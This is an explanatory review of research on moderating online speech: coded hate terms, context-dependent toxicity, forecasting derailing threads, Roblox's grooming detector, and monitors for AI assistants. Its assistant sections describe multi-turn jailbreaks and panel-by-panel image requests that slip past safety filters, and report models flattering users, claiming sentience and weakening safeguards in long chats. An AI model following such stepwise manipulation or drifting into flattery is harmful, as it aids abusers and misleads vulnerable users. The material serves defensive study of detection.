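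Every system missed the emoji codes, such as the "OK" hand sign and the glass of milk. They also missed phrases with many ordinary uses, including "Federal Reserve", and had trouble with recent codes such as "jogger", which became a racist code in 2020 after the shooting of Ahmaud Arbery. On Gab, PREDICT mostly returned open slurs, while the cruder Word2Vec found subtler terms such as "Baltimore". The researchers partly blamed the hate speech filter, an explanation that fits the Perspective results. If a toxicity classifier rates coded posts as mild, a system that discards mild posts before searching will lose many of the posts it needs.

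The scores could be too low or too high. A real code missing from the glossary would have counted as a mistake, making precision look worse than it was. The glossary was also public, so the language models may have seen it in training, which could have raised their scores. The three models, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, were small open models chosen partly so that others could repeat the work. All have since been superseded, and a stronger model would probably make better suggestions. But when coded posts are rare, even a low rate of false suggestions produces a long list for someone to check.

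### Newer tests on forums, reviews and tweets

Extremist forums have vocabularies large enough to need their own dictionaries. For *IYKYK* (2025), de Kock, Talat and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts from Incels, a misogynist forum, and Stormfront, a white supremacist one. They tested whether seven open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 2.5 families, all now superseded, could tell if a given word belonged to a forum's in-group language. Llama 3.3 did best, with F1 scores of 0.80 for Incels and 0.64 for Stormfront. F1 is like F0.5 but gives precision and recall equal weight. The Incels score was higher partly because incels build words from stock parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx", which are easy to spot. Without those words, the best score for Incels fell to 0.71.

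The researchers then asked Llama 3.3 to define the words. It got 44.7% of the Incels terms right when the prompt gave only a general definition of in-group language, and 90.3% when the prompt gave fuller instructions and ten real posts that used the word. Example posts helped with Stormfront too, but accuracy reached only 73.5%, probably because that forum relies more on acronyms and symbols. One such acronym, KLASP, stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", which nobody could work out from context.

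Some of the mistakes would be serious in a conversation with a vulnerable person. Llama 3.3 translated "roping", incel slang for suicide, as forming romantic relationships. Developers often remove toxic text from training data so that models won't reproduce it. This can also leave models less able to understand such text, which De Kock and colleagues suspect contributes to these errors.

Some Chinese speakers on Google Maps hide complaints in restaurant reviews that look positive or neutral, so that other Chinese speakers get the warning but it is lost in machine translation. For example, "bao chi", literally "newspaper eat", sounds like "bu hao chi" ("not tasty") said quickly. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) read 5,391 Chinese-language reviews of American restaurants and found coded language in only 19 (0.35%).

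To find more, they built a dictionary of 100 coded phrases from those reviews and 23 others that had circulated online. They searched a larger collection for matches, checked each result by hand, added any new codes to the dictionary and searched again until they found no new codes. They ended up with 7,744 labelled reviews, 900 of which were coded. Of the 184 different codes, 111 appeared only once, so even a very good list made in advance would have missed many of them.

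Five models then classified the reviews as coded or not. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best overall, with a precision of 0.77, a recall of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.78. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92% of the coded reviews, but a third of its flags were wrong. GPT-5-mini was close behind with an F1 of 0.74, while two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, did much worse. The top three are the most recent general models in any of these experiments, though all three now have successors.

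Their scores depend on a dataset in which about 12% of the reviews were coded. Across the whole set, DeepSeek's precision and recall would mean about 210 false alarms among 6,844 ordinary reviews, or 3%. If only 0.35% of reviews were coded, as in the first sample, the same error rate would reduce precision to about 8%. That estimate may be slightly too low, because about a fifth of the ordinary reviews came from searches for coded ones and were probably harder to classify than average.

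A written policy does not solve the problem either. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) gave eight open models the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, which many governments use and some critics dispute. The models applied it to 11,315 tweets, 17% of which human annotators had labelled antisemitic. The best F1 score was 0.66, which Llama 3.1 70B reached using a prompt with five reasoning steps and a majority vote over 30 runs. Adding the definition's list of examples to a simple prompt made two of the models worse. Telling a model to check for sarcasm, and to ask whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or drawing attention to it, was more useful. The models tested, which also included versions of Gemma 3, Mistral, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, have since been superseded as well.

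### Reclaimed slurs, dialect and other false alarms

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur used against them as a sign of pride or friendship. The spelling is the same as in an attack, and the meaning depends largely on who is speaking and to whom. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited how software handles posts containing such slurs. It used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, aimed at Black people, LGBTQ people and women respectively. Annotators from those communities had labelled each post.

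The audit covered four general models from earlier generations (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective API as a baseline. Chance and Chang measured agreement with the annotators' majority vote using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. For the slur against Black people, nearly every score was below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that accuracy, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

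WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. The comparison puts WildGuard at a disadvantage because it was designed to judge requests to an AI model, not posts to other people, and it has no "reclaimed" label. But a provider might run this kind of classifier alongside an assistant, and people will use their ordinary vocabulary in chats.

Definitions in the prompt helped four of the systems and made two others worse. ShieldGemma improved the most, from an F1 of 0.45 to 0.64, after the researchers added a line saying that reclaimed language did not break the policy. However, it gave lower scores to derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, so it became more lenient overall and more likely to miss real abuse. Chance and Chang also found that, whichever label the models chose, they repeated the definitions' wording in their explanations.

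The annotators often disagreed. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), the study that produced the 300 posts, recruited 21 people through professional networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Each labelled posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. Agreement was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against LGBTQ people and 0.21 for the one against women, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Interviews suggested that annotators' own experience of the words shaped how they read them.

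This weakens the audit's harshest numbers, because a model can't agree closely with a majority vote when the annotators are so divided, and the lowest model scores came on the slur with the least human agreement. It doesn't excuse a system that flags everything, but it does mean that hiring annotators from the affected community, though sensible, won't by itself produce a correct answer for each post. Chance and colleagues asked the annotators to judge each post twice, once supposing the author belonged to the group and once supposing the author was an outsider. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the judgements about an outsider, so in effect it scored conversation within the group as if it came from hostile outsiders.

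Dialect causes a similar problem. Chance and Chang summarise earlier research in which hate speech classifiers associated features of African American English with toxicity because they relied more on certain terms than on how people used them. Lists of codes can lead to the same error. The glossary includes "baby mama" as a racist dog whistle, but Mendelsohn and colleagues note that the term came from African American English, so a search for it will also find speakers of that dialect. Sasse and colleagues warn that EarShot might label minority speech as coded too often, but they don't estimate how often.

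Even native speakers can find it hard to tell coded language from ordinary speech. The two people who labelled the Chinese reviews agreed almost perfectly overall, but their recurring disagreements were about dialect. One suspected code turned out to be an ordinary Beijing expression. Wan and colleagues decided to count a phrase as coded only if the writer had deliberately disguised its meaning. The rule is reasonable, but a classifier can't easily apply it because a dialect spelling and a disguise may look the same.

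Other false alarms don't involve community speech. Patel and colleagues examined 260 tweets that all eight of their models had misclassified. Offensive language, tone or stereotypes accounted for 28% of the errors, quotations and news reports for 25%, and opinions for 21%. Most of the false alarms were posts that merely sounded hostile, and most of the missed antisemitism was in quotations and news-style posts. The models also flagged a misspelling of "likes" that formed a slur, and a tweet about the baseball player Kiké Hernández, whose first name resembles the same slur but is familiar to people who follow baseball.

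### Pairing specialists with models

In some teams, software proposes terms and people who know the subject decide on them. The Conversation's *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation* describes a project at American University. The team began with 46 terms from an American Jewish Committee glossary and collected posts containing them from several social media sites. Researchers trained in the history of antisemitism read the posts and found 24 more terms. One was "DOTR", short for "Day of the Rope", a reference to a novel by a neo-Nazi.

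The team also built a tool to continue the search. It picks out words that are frequent in a post but rare on the platform as a whole, and checks whether they appear in similar contexts to known antisemitic terms. The team then uses news coverage and surveys to track which terms the public has picked up. "Cultural Marxism" spread widely, while a phrase that blamed Jews for COVID-19 vaccines soon disappeared. The article doesn't give an error rate for the tool, so it is better evidence of how such a team works than of how well the software performs.

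De Kock and colleagues give some idea of the human workload. They used a statistical method to select 3,050 candidate words from each forum, based on who used them and when. Doctoral researchers who specialise in these communities then read ten posts for each word and decided whether the word would make them suspect that a writer belonged to the group. They accepted 1,401 of the words from Incels but only 399 from Stormfront, or about seven rejections for every acceptance on the Stormfront list. One specialist judged all the words from each forum, and a second opinion on every word would have doubled the work.

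Specialists can also help a model use their findings. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.2 3B, both since superseded, on incident reports that experts at two advocacy groups had labelled. The models sorted the incidents by type, such as assault, vandalism or the use of old antisemitic tropes. Precise definitions helped most with rhetoric, and worked examples with physical acts. With the forum slang, by contrast, example posts helped most. This is probably because a specialist can write down a trope's history, whereas a model can often work out what a slang word means from seeing people use it.

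### What a provider can reuse

A provider can use existing models and glossaries to detect coded language. GPT-3 could explain most of the glossary when prompted well, GPT-4 outscored the general public at spotting dog whistles, and current models are far more capable than either. Glossaries are useful as long as the provider treats a match as a reason to look closer, not as proof. The most successful approach in these tests gave a model the phrase, its possible hidden meaning and enough surrounding text to judge. An assistant's provider usually has more of that text than Kruk and colleagues did, since it can look at earlier messages in the conversation.

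Methods for finding new codes carry over less well to AI assistants. EarShot and the American University tool both search large collections of posts in which many people use the same codes. A private conversation may contain a new word only once, with no other examples to compare it with. The posts that would explain it are on forums the provider doesn't run. Searching everyone's private chats for similar uses would raise the privacy objections that Geist makes, and where harmful use is rare, it would mostly turn up innocent people.

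The provider therefore needs people who follow those communities, either on its own staff or at organisations that already track them. They can send it each new term with a definition, a few real posts and a note on who uses the word innocently. The provider also needs people who follow communities beyond the American far right, because most of these tests were in English and the Chinese reviews show that codes can be very local. For "roping", a short entry like this could be enough to make a model ask about suicide instead of romance.

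## Judging a message by the thread around it

A definition can explain a word such as "roping", but some threats use only ordinary words. Suppose a woman posts that she will testify against her landlord on Friday. Someone replies, "Is yours the blue house by the school?" A second person answers that it is, and that the side gate doesn't lock. A third mentions that she works nights until Thursday, and the first writes, "Good to know." No single reply contains an insult, a code or an explicit threat, but together, under that post, they show a witness that strangers know where she lives and how to get in.

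If she had asked her neighbours to feed her cat while she was at work, the same four replies would be helpful. Someone who sees only the remark about the gate can't tell which thread it came from. How much a platform misses by reading comments one at a time depends on how common such cases are, and early studies seemed to disagree about that.

### How often context changes the verdict

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave two groups of crowd workers the same 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. One group saw each comment alone. The other also saw the title of the discussion and the "parent", the comment being answered. Three people in each group judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of the discussion. The groups disagreed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine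 were judged toxic only with context, and four only without it.

The researchers also trained classifiers on larger sets of comments and found no evidence that including the parent comment made the classifiers more accurate.

Context rarely mattered for a random comment, which seems to support judging comments one at a time, but it mattered for more than half of the toxic ones. The group with context called 16 of the 250 comments toxic, and the group without it had judged nine of those 16 not toxic. Sixteen comments are too few for a reliable percentage, and any two groups of three people would have disagreed about some of them.

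Several of the same researchers then ran a larger comparison in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), using 10,000 random comments from news sites. Ten people had already rated each comment without its parent, and five new raters now judged it with the parent in view. The yes-or-no verdict changed for about 5.3% of comments, almost exactly the earlier figure. The share of raters who found a comment toxic changed for 33.9% of comments, but some of those changes come from the difference in group size. One objector among ten raters gives a score of 10%, which a group of five can't produce.

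This time, context more often made a comment look milder. "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile until the reader learns that it answers a question about a film's title.

Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, found a much larger effect. Crowd workers labelled 6,846 Reddit comments as hate, neutral or counter-speech (replies that challenge hate). Again, separate groups saw the comment alone or with the comment it replied to. The detailed figures imply that about 38% of judgements changed, roughly seven times the rate in the other two studies, though the abstract overstates this by reporting that most did.

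Most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the comments. The first two studies sampled at random, and most random comments are harmless with or without their parent comments. Yu and colleagues searched Reddit for a long list of hate words and kept pairs in which the comment or its parent contained one. About half the comments in their set were hate or counter-speech, whereas 6% of those in the small Wikipedia sample were toxic. They also used three labels instead of two, which gave a verdict more ways to change.

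So the 5% figure is a fair estimate for everything people post. A review queue holds only flagged comments, which makes it more like the Reddit set, and context may change a large minority of decisions there.

Reading comments in the Reddit set without their context caused errors in both directions. Of the comments that counted as hate in context, 34% looked neutral alone and 8% looked like counter-speech. In one pair, the parent comment wished violence on a woman, and the reply was "A brick is more effective." Of the comments that counted as counter-speech in context, 19% looked like hate alone, since people who object to hate often do so rudely. A platform that judged each comment alone would leave up more than 40% of the hate and might penalise almost a fifth of the counter-speech.

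Software also has trouble with abuse that depends on earlier comments. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calling the Bluff*, cite an earlier test in which BERT, an older language model, detected 60.1% of identity-directed abuse overall but only 25.3% of the abuse that depended on earlier comments. Adding the parent comment significantly improved the classifiers that Yu, Blanco and Hong trained on Reddit. Xenos and colleagues found that it also reduced the errors of Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, but only on comments whose ratings had shifted noticeably with context. Across all 10,000 comments the benefit disappeared, because most of them didn't need context. That probably explains why the 2020 classifiers showed no gain.

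Xenos and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from a comment alone, whether reading the parent comment was likely to change the verdict. A platform could use such a model to decide when a reviewer needs to read further up the thread.

Raters in all three experiments saw only one earlier comment. That would not be enough in the landlord thread, where the comment before "Good to know" is about night shifts and the post about testifying is further up. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried showing raters more of the discussion, but they then tended to ignore the context completely. These studies therefore probably undercount threats that build up over several messages.

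### Forecasting where a discussion is heading

Even a reviewer who reads the whole thread may be too late to prevent harm. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) asked whether the first two comments of a civil discussion already contain signs that it will end in a personal attack. They collected 1,270 Wikipedia discussions that began politely, half of which ended in an attack. They paired each discussion that ended in an attack with one from the same talk page that stayed civil, so that a program couldn't predict attacks just by learning which topics cause fights.

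The task was to read the opening comment and first reply of two discussions and pick the one that would turn nasty. Guessing would be right half the time. The majority vote of volunteers was right for 72% of 100 pairs. A model based on politeness and the type of opening comment was right 61.6% of the time, or 64.9% with toxicity scores added. Direct questions and sentences starting with "you" were more common before attacks, while thanks, greetings and hedges such as "it seems" were more common in discussions that stayed civil.

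A moderator watching a live discussion has no second one to compare it with and doesn't know how long it will last. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, built a model called CRAFT for this situation. One neural network converts each new comment into a list of numbers. A second combines that list with a running summary of the discussion so far, and a third turns the updated summary into a probability that an attack will follow:

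hₙ = f(hₙ₋₁, cₙ) and pₙ = g(hₙ)

Here cₙ is the nth comment, hₙ is the summary after that comment, and pₙ is the probability of an attack. CRAFT raises an alert the first time pₙ passes a fixed threshold. The researchers had only a few thousand labelled discussions, too few to train the whole system, so they first trained it to generate replies in a million unlabelled discussions, much as one would train a chatbot, and then trained it to forecast attacks.

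CRAFT classified 66.5% of the Wikipedia discussions correctly. When it correctly predicted an attack, its first alert came an average of three comments before the attack and gave moderators at least three hours' notice in more than half of these discussions. When the researchers shuffled the comments that preceded an alert, the forecast changed in about a fifth of cases, so the order of comments had some influence.

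CRAFT caught 77.1% of the attacks but also raised false alarms in 44.1% of the discussions that stayed civil. Half of the test discussions ended in attacks, far more than on any real site. If only 10 in 1,000 discussions did, the same rates would give about 8 correct alerts and 437 false ones.

Newer models have improved on this only moderately. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on 19,578 discussions from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. CRAFT was 62.8% accurate and raised false alerts in 55.5% of the civil discussions. The best model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, was 71.0% accurate and raised false alerts in 34.2%. Current models may do better.

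In one study, people raised fewer false alarms than a model did, apparently because they were better at judging when to wait. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) had nine volunteers play a game in which they revealed a discussion one comment at a time and decided at each step whether to raise an alert or read on. In their second round, the volunteers gave false alerts in 15.6% of civil discussions, compared with 36.2% for Gemma 2 on the same material. But they caught only 55.6% of the attacks, so their overall accuracy was about the same as the model's.

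The players raised alerts at a lower average level of tension than the model did, by the model's estimate (0.61 against 0.72), so they were not simply waiting for more evidence. They seem to have held back when they expected a quarrel to die down. Tension fell straight after 61% of the model's alerts but only 24% of the players'. Kim and colleagues then added a step in which a language model simulates possible next replies. If some of them would calm things down, the system waits for another comment. This cut false alarms substantially without reducing accuracy. The players were only nine volunteers, but the result suggests that acting on every tense moment is part of the problem, however good the estimate of tension is.

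The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after it. *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022) describes Wikipedia moderators who already step into discussions before they go wrong but have to find and follow them by hand. For these moderators, a false alarm wastes some reading time. A tool that warns the participants directly may irritate people who were handling a disagreement well. In an earlier trial of such a tool, which Kim and colleagues cite, 62% of users said false alarms were common. If a platform automatically locked threads at CRAFT's error rates, nearly all the threads it locked would have stayed civil.

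### Reading a whole conversation with an assistant

For an AI provider, the closest equivalent to a derailing thread is a conversation in which a user leads the model step by step towards help it would refuse if asked outright. Attempts to get around a model's rules are called jailbreaks, and a jailbreak spread over several messages is hard to recognise from any single message.

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, measured how much the extra messages help. They define harm amplification as an assistant letting malicious users do things they couldn't do alone, or act on a larger scale. They took harmful goals from published safety tests and had a language model play the user. In one version, the user stated the whole goal in a single request. In the other, the user followed a plan of about four steps and adapted each message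 to the assistant's last answer. A classifier judged whether the assistant had given harmful help. The researchers also repeated the conversations with their own monitor, TrajSafe, running.

| Assistant | Harmful help, single request | Harmful help, conversation | Harmful help, conversation with TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9% | 86.4% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 42.4% | 0.8% |
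| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 14.4% | 0.8% |

Part of the increase in the third column is expected because an assistant that replies several times has more chances to give harmful help. All three models are also small, and newer models have overtaken them. Still, GPT-5-mini gave harmful help in about one conversation in seven but never in response to a single request, so a provider that tested it only with single requests would have thought it safe.

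TrajSafe is a small language model that reads the conversation before each reply. It can let the assistant answer normally, or tell it to ask what the user is trying to do, leave out certain details, steer towards a safer aim or refuse. With TrajSafe, the share of harmless conversations in which Llama refused unnecessarily rose only from 8.9% to 11.6%. With an open safety classifier from OpenAI that saw the same conversation history, about 30% of the malicious conversations were still harmful, and unnecessary refusals rose to more than half of the harmless ones. TrajSafe had an advantage because it had trained on scenarios from the same sources as the test, but it still cut Llama's harmful conversations from 73% to 15% on tasks from an unrelated benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that simulated users can't reproduce the variety of real attackers.

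The option to ask a question can also make a false alarm less harmful. If the monitor wrongly flags a novelist who is writing about a poisoning, the novelist may only have to explain the scene.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Zscaler, deals only with detection. It describes a detector that works at two levels, rather like CRAFT. One network summarises each message separately. A second processes the summaries together, along with each message's position and author, and can also use individual words from any message.

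The design saves computing power. A standard language model compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Reading 24 messages of 256 tokens together takes 6,144², or about 38 million, comparisons in each layer of the network. Reading them separately takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, plus a relatively small number for the second network.

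On a test of 14,038 conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose Anthropic model that now has a successor, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. The comparison favours the detector because it was trained on nearly 100,000 conversations containing similar kinds of attack. Zscaler also has a commercial interest in the result.

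The comparisons with weaker systems may be more informative. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, caught 36.2% of the jailbreaks when it read only the last four messages. Another version read the whole conversation and answered separate questions about the user's intent, the possible harm and known tactics. It caught 37.0% by majority vote. When Hu and colleagues replaced their second network with a plain average of the message summaries, recall fell to 75.6%. So a model has to learn how messages relate to one another, as well as read the full conversation. That may be another reason adding a parent comment did so little for the classifiers of 2020.

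About 42% of the test conversations were jailbreaks, and some of them were synthetic. If one real conversation in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the same error rates would produce about 30 false alarms for every attack caught. The actual number might be lower, because the test included harmless conversations designed to resemble attacks. The detector reads only the last 24 messages, so it could miss something a user set up earlier, and it keeps nothing from previous chats. The test scored each conversation after the user's final message, so it doesn't show how early the detector would have flagged an attack.

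A series of pictures can also carry a meaning that none of them has alone. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two drawings from a 1936 Nazi picture book. In one, a prosperous couple consult a thin Jewish lawyer. In the other, the couple look poor and the lawyer has become fat and rich. The accusation that he cheated them appears only when a reader sees both. Image generators can now keep characters and settings consistent from one request to the next, so a user can make this kind of story panel by panel.

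The researchers took 55 stories from the message board 4chan, nearly all of them hateful towards a social group, and turned them into sequences of two to five ordinary-looking requests. They tested these sequences on five commercial image models, 4,950 times in all. More than 80% of the full sets of images from each model conveyed the intended story, and for GPT Image 2 the figure was 99.0%.

They then tested safety software on 969 hateful sequences and 990 harmless ones that closely resembled them. Models built for image safety caught at most 34.9% of the hateful sequences, and one caught none. A general-purpose model that can read images caught 67.5%. The best method for finished images, which described them together and then judged the description, caught 80.2%. A monitor that read the user's accumulated requests caught 97.3%, with false alarms in 1.8% of harmless sessions, and could stop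 the session before the story was complete.

The requests probably reveal more than the pictures because the user has to state what a viewer would have to infer. The image generator's provider is therefore in a better position than the platform where the images end up, which receives only the pictures. But the researchers wrote all the requests themselves, and users who knew about the monitor might phrase theirs more carefully.

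### When the assistant's own replies drift

The detectors described so far mostly look for a user with bad intentions. A conversation can also go wrong because of what the assistant writes. The model produces each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so a small lapse can make a larger one more likely. Platforms never had this problem with their moderation software because it classified conversations without taking part in them.

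In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training weakened. This reportedly happened in the conversations of Adam Raine, the teenager whose case Hinduja discusses.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for a milder form of it. The benchmark checks whether a model encourages unhealthy attachment, for instance by flattering users, claiming human experiences or presenting itself as a replacement for other people. Ravi Iyer, who gave the "nice sweater" example, is one of the researchers, and the benchmark similarly looks for harm that ordinary content rules miss. It draws on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The main test uses only opening messages, some of them rewritten. A second test uses 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first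 reply was fine but a later one broke a requirement.

Grok-4.7, the best model tested, failed 13.8% of the checks on opening messages and 20.1% of those on longer conversations. GPT-6 Astra, which came second, failed 19.2% and 24.0%. These increases are weaker evidence of drift than they seem. In the longer conversations, a model failed a check if any of its replies broke the requirement, so it had more chances to fail. The researchers had also picked conversations in which ChatGPT slipped after the first turn, so the later messages were likely to be difficult.

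Another limitation is that at each turn the models replied to the original conversation, which contained ChatGPT's earlier replies instead of their own. The test therefore shows how a model responds partway through a conversation with ChatGPT, but can't show how a model's own lapses might build on one another. Five turns are also very few compared with the months Raine spent talking to ChatGPT.

The rankings are better evidence that testing only opening messages is insufficient. Models that ranked high on opening messages generally ranked high in longer conversations too, but Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth to 11th and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th. Both became much more likely to flatter users and imitate casual human speech in the longer conversations. Their successor, Claude Opus 5.5, went from fourth to fifth.

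For much longer conversations, the evidence is mostly observational. Huang and colleagues cite a study of chat logs from users who reported psychological harm. In those logs, chatbots claimed to be sentient much more often in longer conversations. The length may have contributed to the claims, but the claims may also have kept people talking.

A provider could test for drift much as Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested their raters. It would give the model the same message twice, once alone and once at the end of a long conversation the model had taken part in, and compare the replies. Some replies should differ. For example, a question about medicine doses calls for a more careful answer if the user mentioned suicide an hour earlier. Someone would still have to decide which differences show good use of context and which show that the model has stopped following its rules.

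## Adding up weak signals over weeks and separate chats

Even a monitor that reads a whole conversation misses what the same person wrote in a different one last week. Grooming, in which an adult slowly wins a child's trust in order to abuse them, can take weeks or months. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) describes two broad stages. The adult first swaps personal details with the child and builds trust. Software has trouble telling the chat from an ordinary one at this stage. Later the adult introduces sexual topics, tries to isolate the child from other people and arranges to meet. The 497 complete grooming chats in the paper's dataset averaged about 2,000 messages each.

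The gaming platform Roblox has released the code of the system it uses to look for grooming. Its chief safety officer, Matt Kaufman, told reporters that the company's older filters look at just one or a few lines of text, according to Newsday. Kaufman said that works for profanity, but grooming becomes apparent over a very long period.

### Why a better message filter is not enough

Roblox users send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day. Suppose a filter checked each one for grooming and was wrong about only 0.1% of the harmless messages. Since nearly all messages are harmless, the number of false flags each day would be about

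6,100,000,000 × 0.001 = 6,100,000

If a reviewer could check 500 flags a day, Roblox would need about 12,000 reviewers to review the false flags alone. Roblox says its grooming detector helped staff submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation in the first half of 2025, or six to seven a day. The imaginary filter would raise nearly a million false flags for each of those reports. To raise only 1,000 false flags a day, it would have to wrongly flag no more than one in six million harmless messages.

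No filter that checks single messages is likely to be that accurate, because the early messages in a grooming chat are often ordinary. "Where are you from?" is a natural thing for one child to ask another.

Judging users instead of messages reduces the number of false flags. More than 111 million people use Roblox each day, and they send about 55 messages each on average. A system that judged each user once a day and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would raise about 111,000 false flags a day. That is still far too many, but each judgement can draw on dozens of messages, which could make the system wrong less often.

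### From a chat message to a score

Roblox has used a system called Sentinel since late 2024. It captures text chat in one-minute snapshots and turns each message into an embedding, a vector that reflects its meaning, like the ones EarShot used to look for new codes. So "Where do you live?" and "what town r u in" should have similar embeddings even though they share no words.

Sentinel compares each embedding with two collections of earlier messages. The harmful index contains snippets from conversations in which moderators found clear evidence of child endangerment and took action. It has only 13,000 examples, because confirmed cases are rare. The safe index comes from users with no safety violations and a long record of good behaviour. Roblox built it from its own chats rather than general text so that the system would recognise players' slang as normal. (Roblox's announcement calls the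 safe index "positive", while its code uses "positive" for the harmful one.)

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors, a and b, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths. The answer is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the answer is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

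Roblox's *Sentinel* scores each message using the ratio between its similarity to harmful examples and its similarity to safe ones. According to the documentation, a score above 0.1 means the message is closer to the harmful examples, and the software gives unclear messages a score of 0. "Hey, how are you?" would match the safe examples and "Where are you from?" the harmful ones, but a single question like that isn't enough for a flag. The documentation gives the example of a user who asks for pictures, then where the other person lives, then whether their parents are home. Each question could be innocent, but few people have an innocent reason to ask all three.

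### Why Sentinel measures skewness

Sentinel next looks at the scores of one user's recent messages together. A simple average could hide a few alarming messages among many harmless ones. By default, the software therefore measures skewness, which shows how lopsided a set of numbers is. For n scores x₁, x₂, … xₙ with mean m, the formula is

skewness = [Σ(xᵢ − m)³ / n] / s³

where s is the standard deviation, √[Σ(xᵢ − m)² / n]. Cubing keeps the sign of each difference from the mean and gives large differences much more weight. A few scores far above the mean therefore produce a large positive result.

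Suppose a user sends 50 messages, of which 47 score 0 and three score 0.9. The mean is 2.7/50 = 0.054. Each high score is 0.846 above the mean, which cubed is about 0.606. Each zero is 0.054 below the mean, which cubed is about −0.00016. The average of all 50 cubes is about 0.0362. The standard deviation is about 0.214, and dividing the average by its cube gives a skewness of about 3.7. Inductive Automation's software documentation for *system.math.skewness* gives a rule of thumb that anything above 1 is highly skewed.

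A second user sends 25 messages that score 0.044 and 25 that score 0.064. The mean is again 0.054, but the differences above and below it cancel out, so the skewness is 0. A system that compared only the means would rate these two users as equally risky.

The table adds three more invented users. Its last column shows the mean of each user's three highest scores, which Roblox's software offers as an alternative to skewness.

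| One user's scores | Mean | Skewness | Mean of top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 at 0, three at 0.9 | 0.054 | 3.7 | 0.90 |
| 25 at 0.044, 25 at 0.064 | 0.054 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 470 at 0, 30 at 0.9 | 0.054 | 3.7 | 0.90 |
| 49 at 0, one at 0.9 | 0.018 | 6.9 | 0.30 |
| 25 at 0, 25 at 0.9 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.90 |

The user with 500 messages has ten times as many high scores as the first user but the same skewness. Roblox wanted a measure that doesn't rise just because a user sends more messages, since a simple count of matches would make talkative children look dangerous.

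The last two rows show a weakness. One high score in 50 produces a higher skewness than three do, and a user with half their messages alarming gets a skewness of 0. On skewness alone, a child who once asked where somebody lives would rank above an adult who asked three such questions. Roblox says that one message can't trigger a flag, so its system presumably has other conditions. Ordinary filters should also catch someone more easily when half their messages are alarming.

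Roblox still recommends skewness for platforms where some users are much more active than others. The default version needs at least ten scores, so it doesn't work for someone who has barely started talking. ROOST, an organisation that shares open safety tools, helped Roblox improve the software for use elsewhere. Version 2.0 lets a platform compare the scoring methods on its own labelled cases, but the platform has to supply its own examples for both indexes.

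### What happens after a flag

When a user's pattern looks risky enough, Sentinel passes the case to trained analysts, who are typically former CIA or FBI agents or other experts. Naren Koneru, a Roblox vice president of engineering, told reporters that the company then looks up the user's other conversations, friends and games. In version 2.0, reviewers can also see which known examples a message resembled, so they have more than a number to check.

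The analysts' decisions then go back into the system, which adds newly confirmed cases to the harmful index. This helps Sentinel keep up as groomers change their wording. But analysts can only confirm cases that reach them, so the index won't include examples of a style of grooming that Sentinel, other filters and user reports have all missed. A groomer with a clean record could even supply examples for the safe index.

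### What Roblox's results leave out

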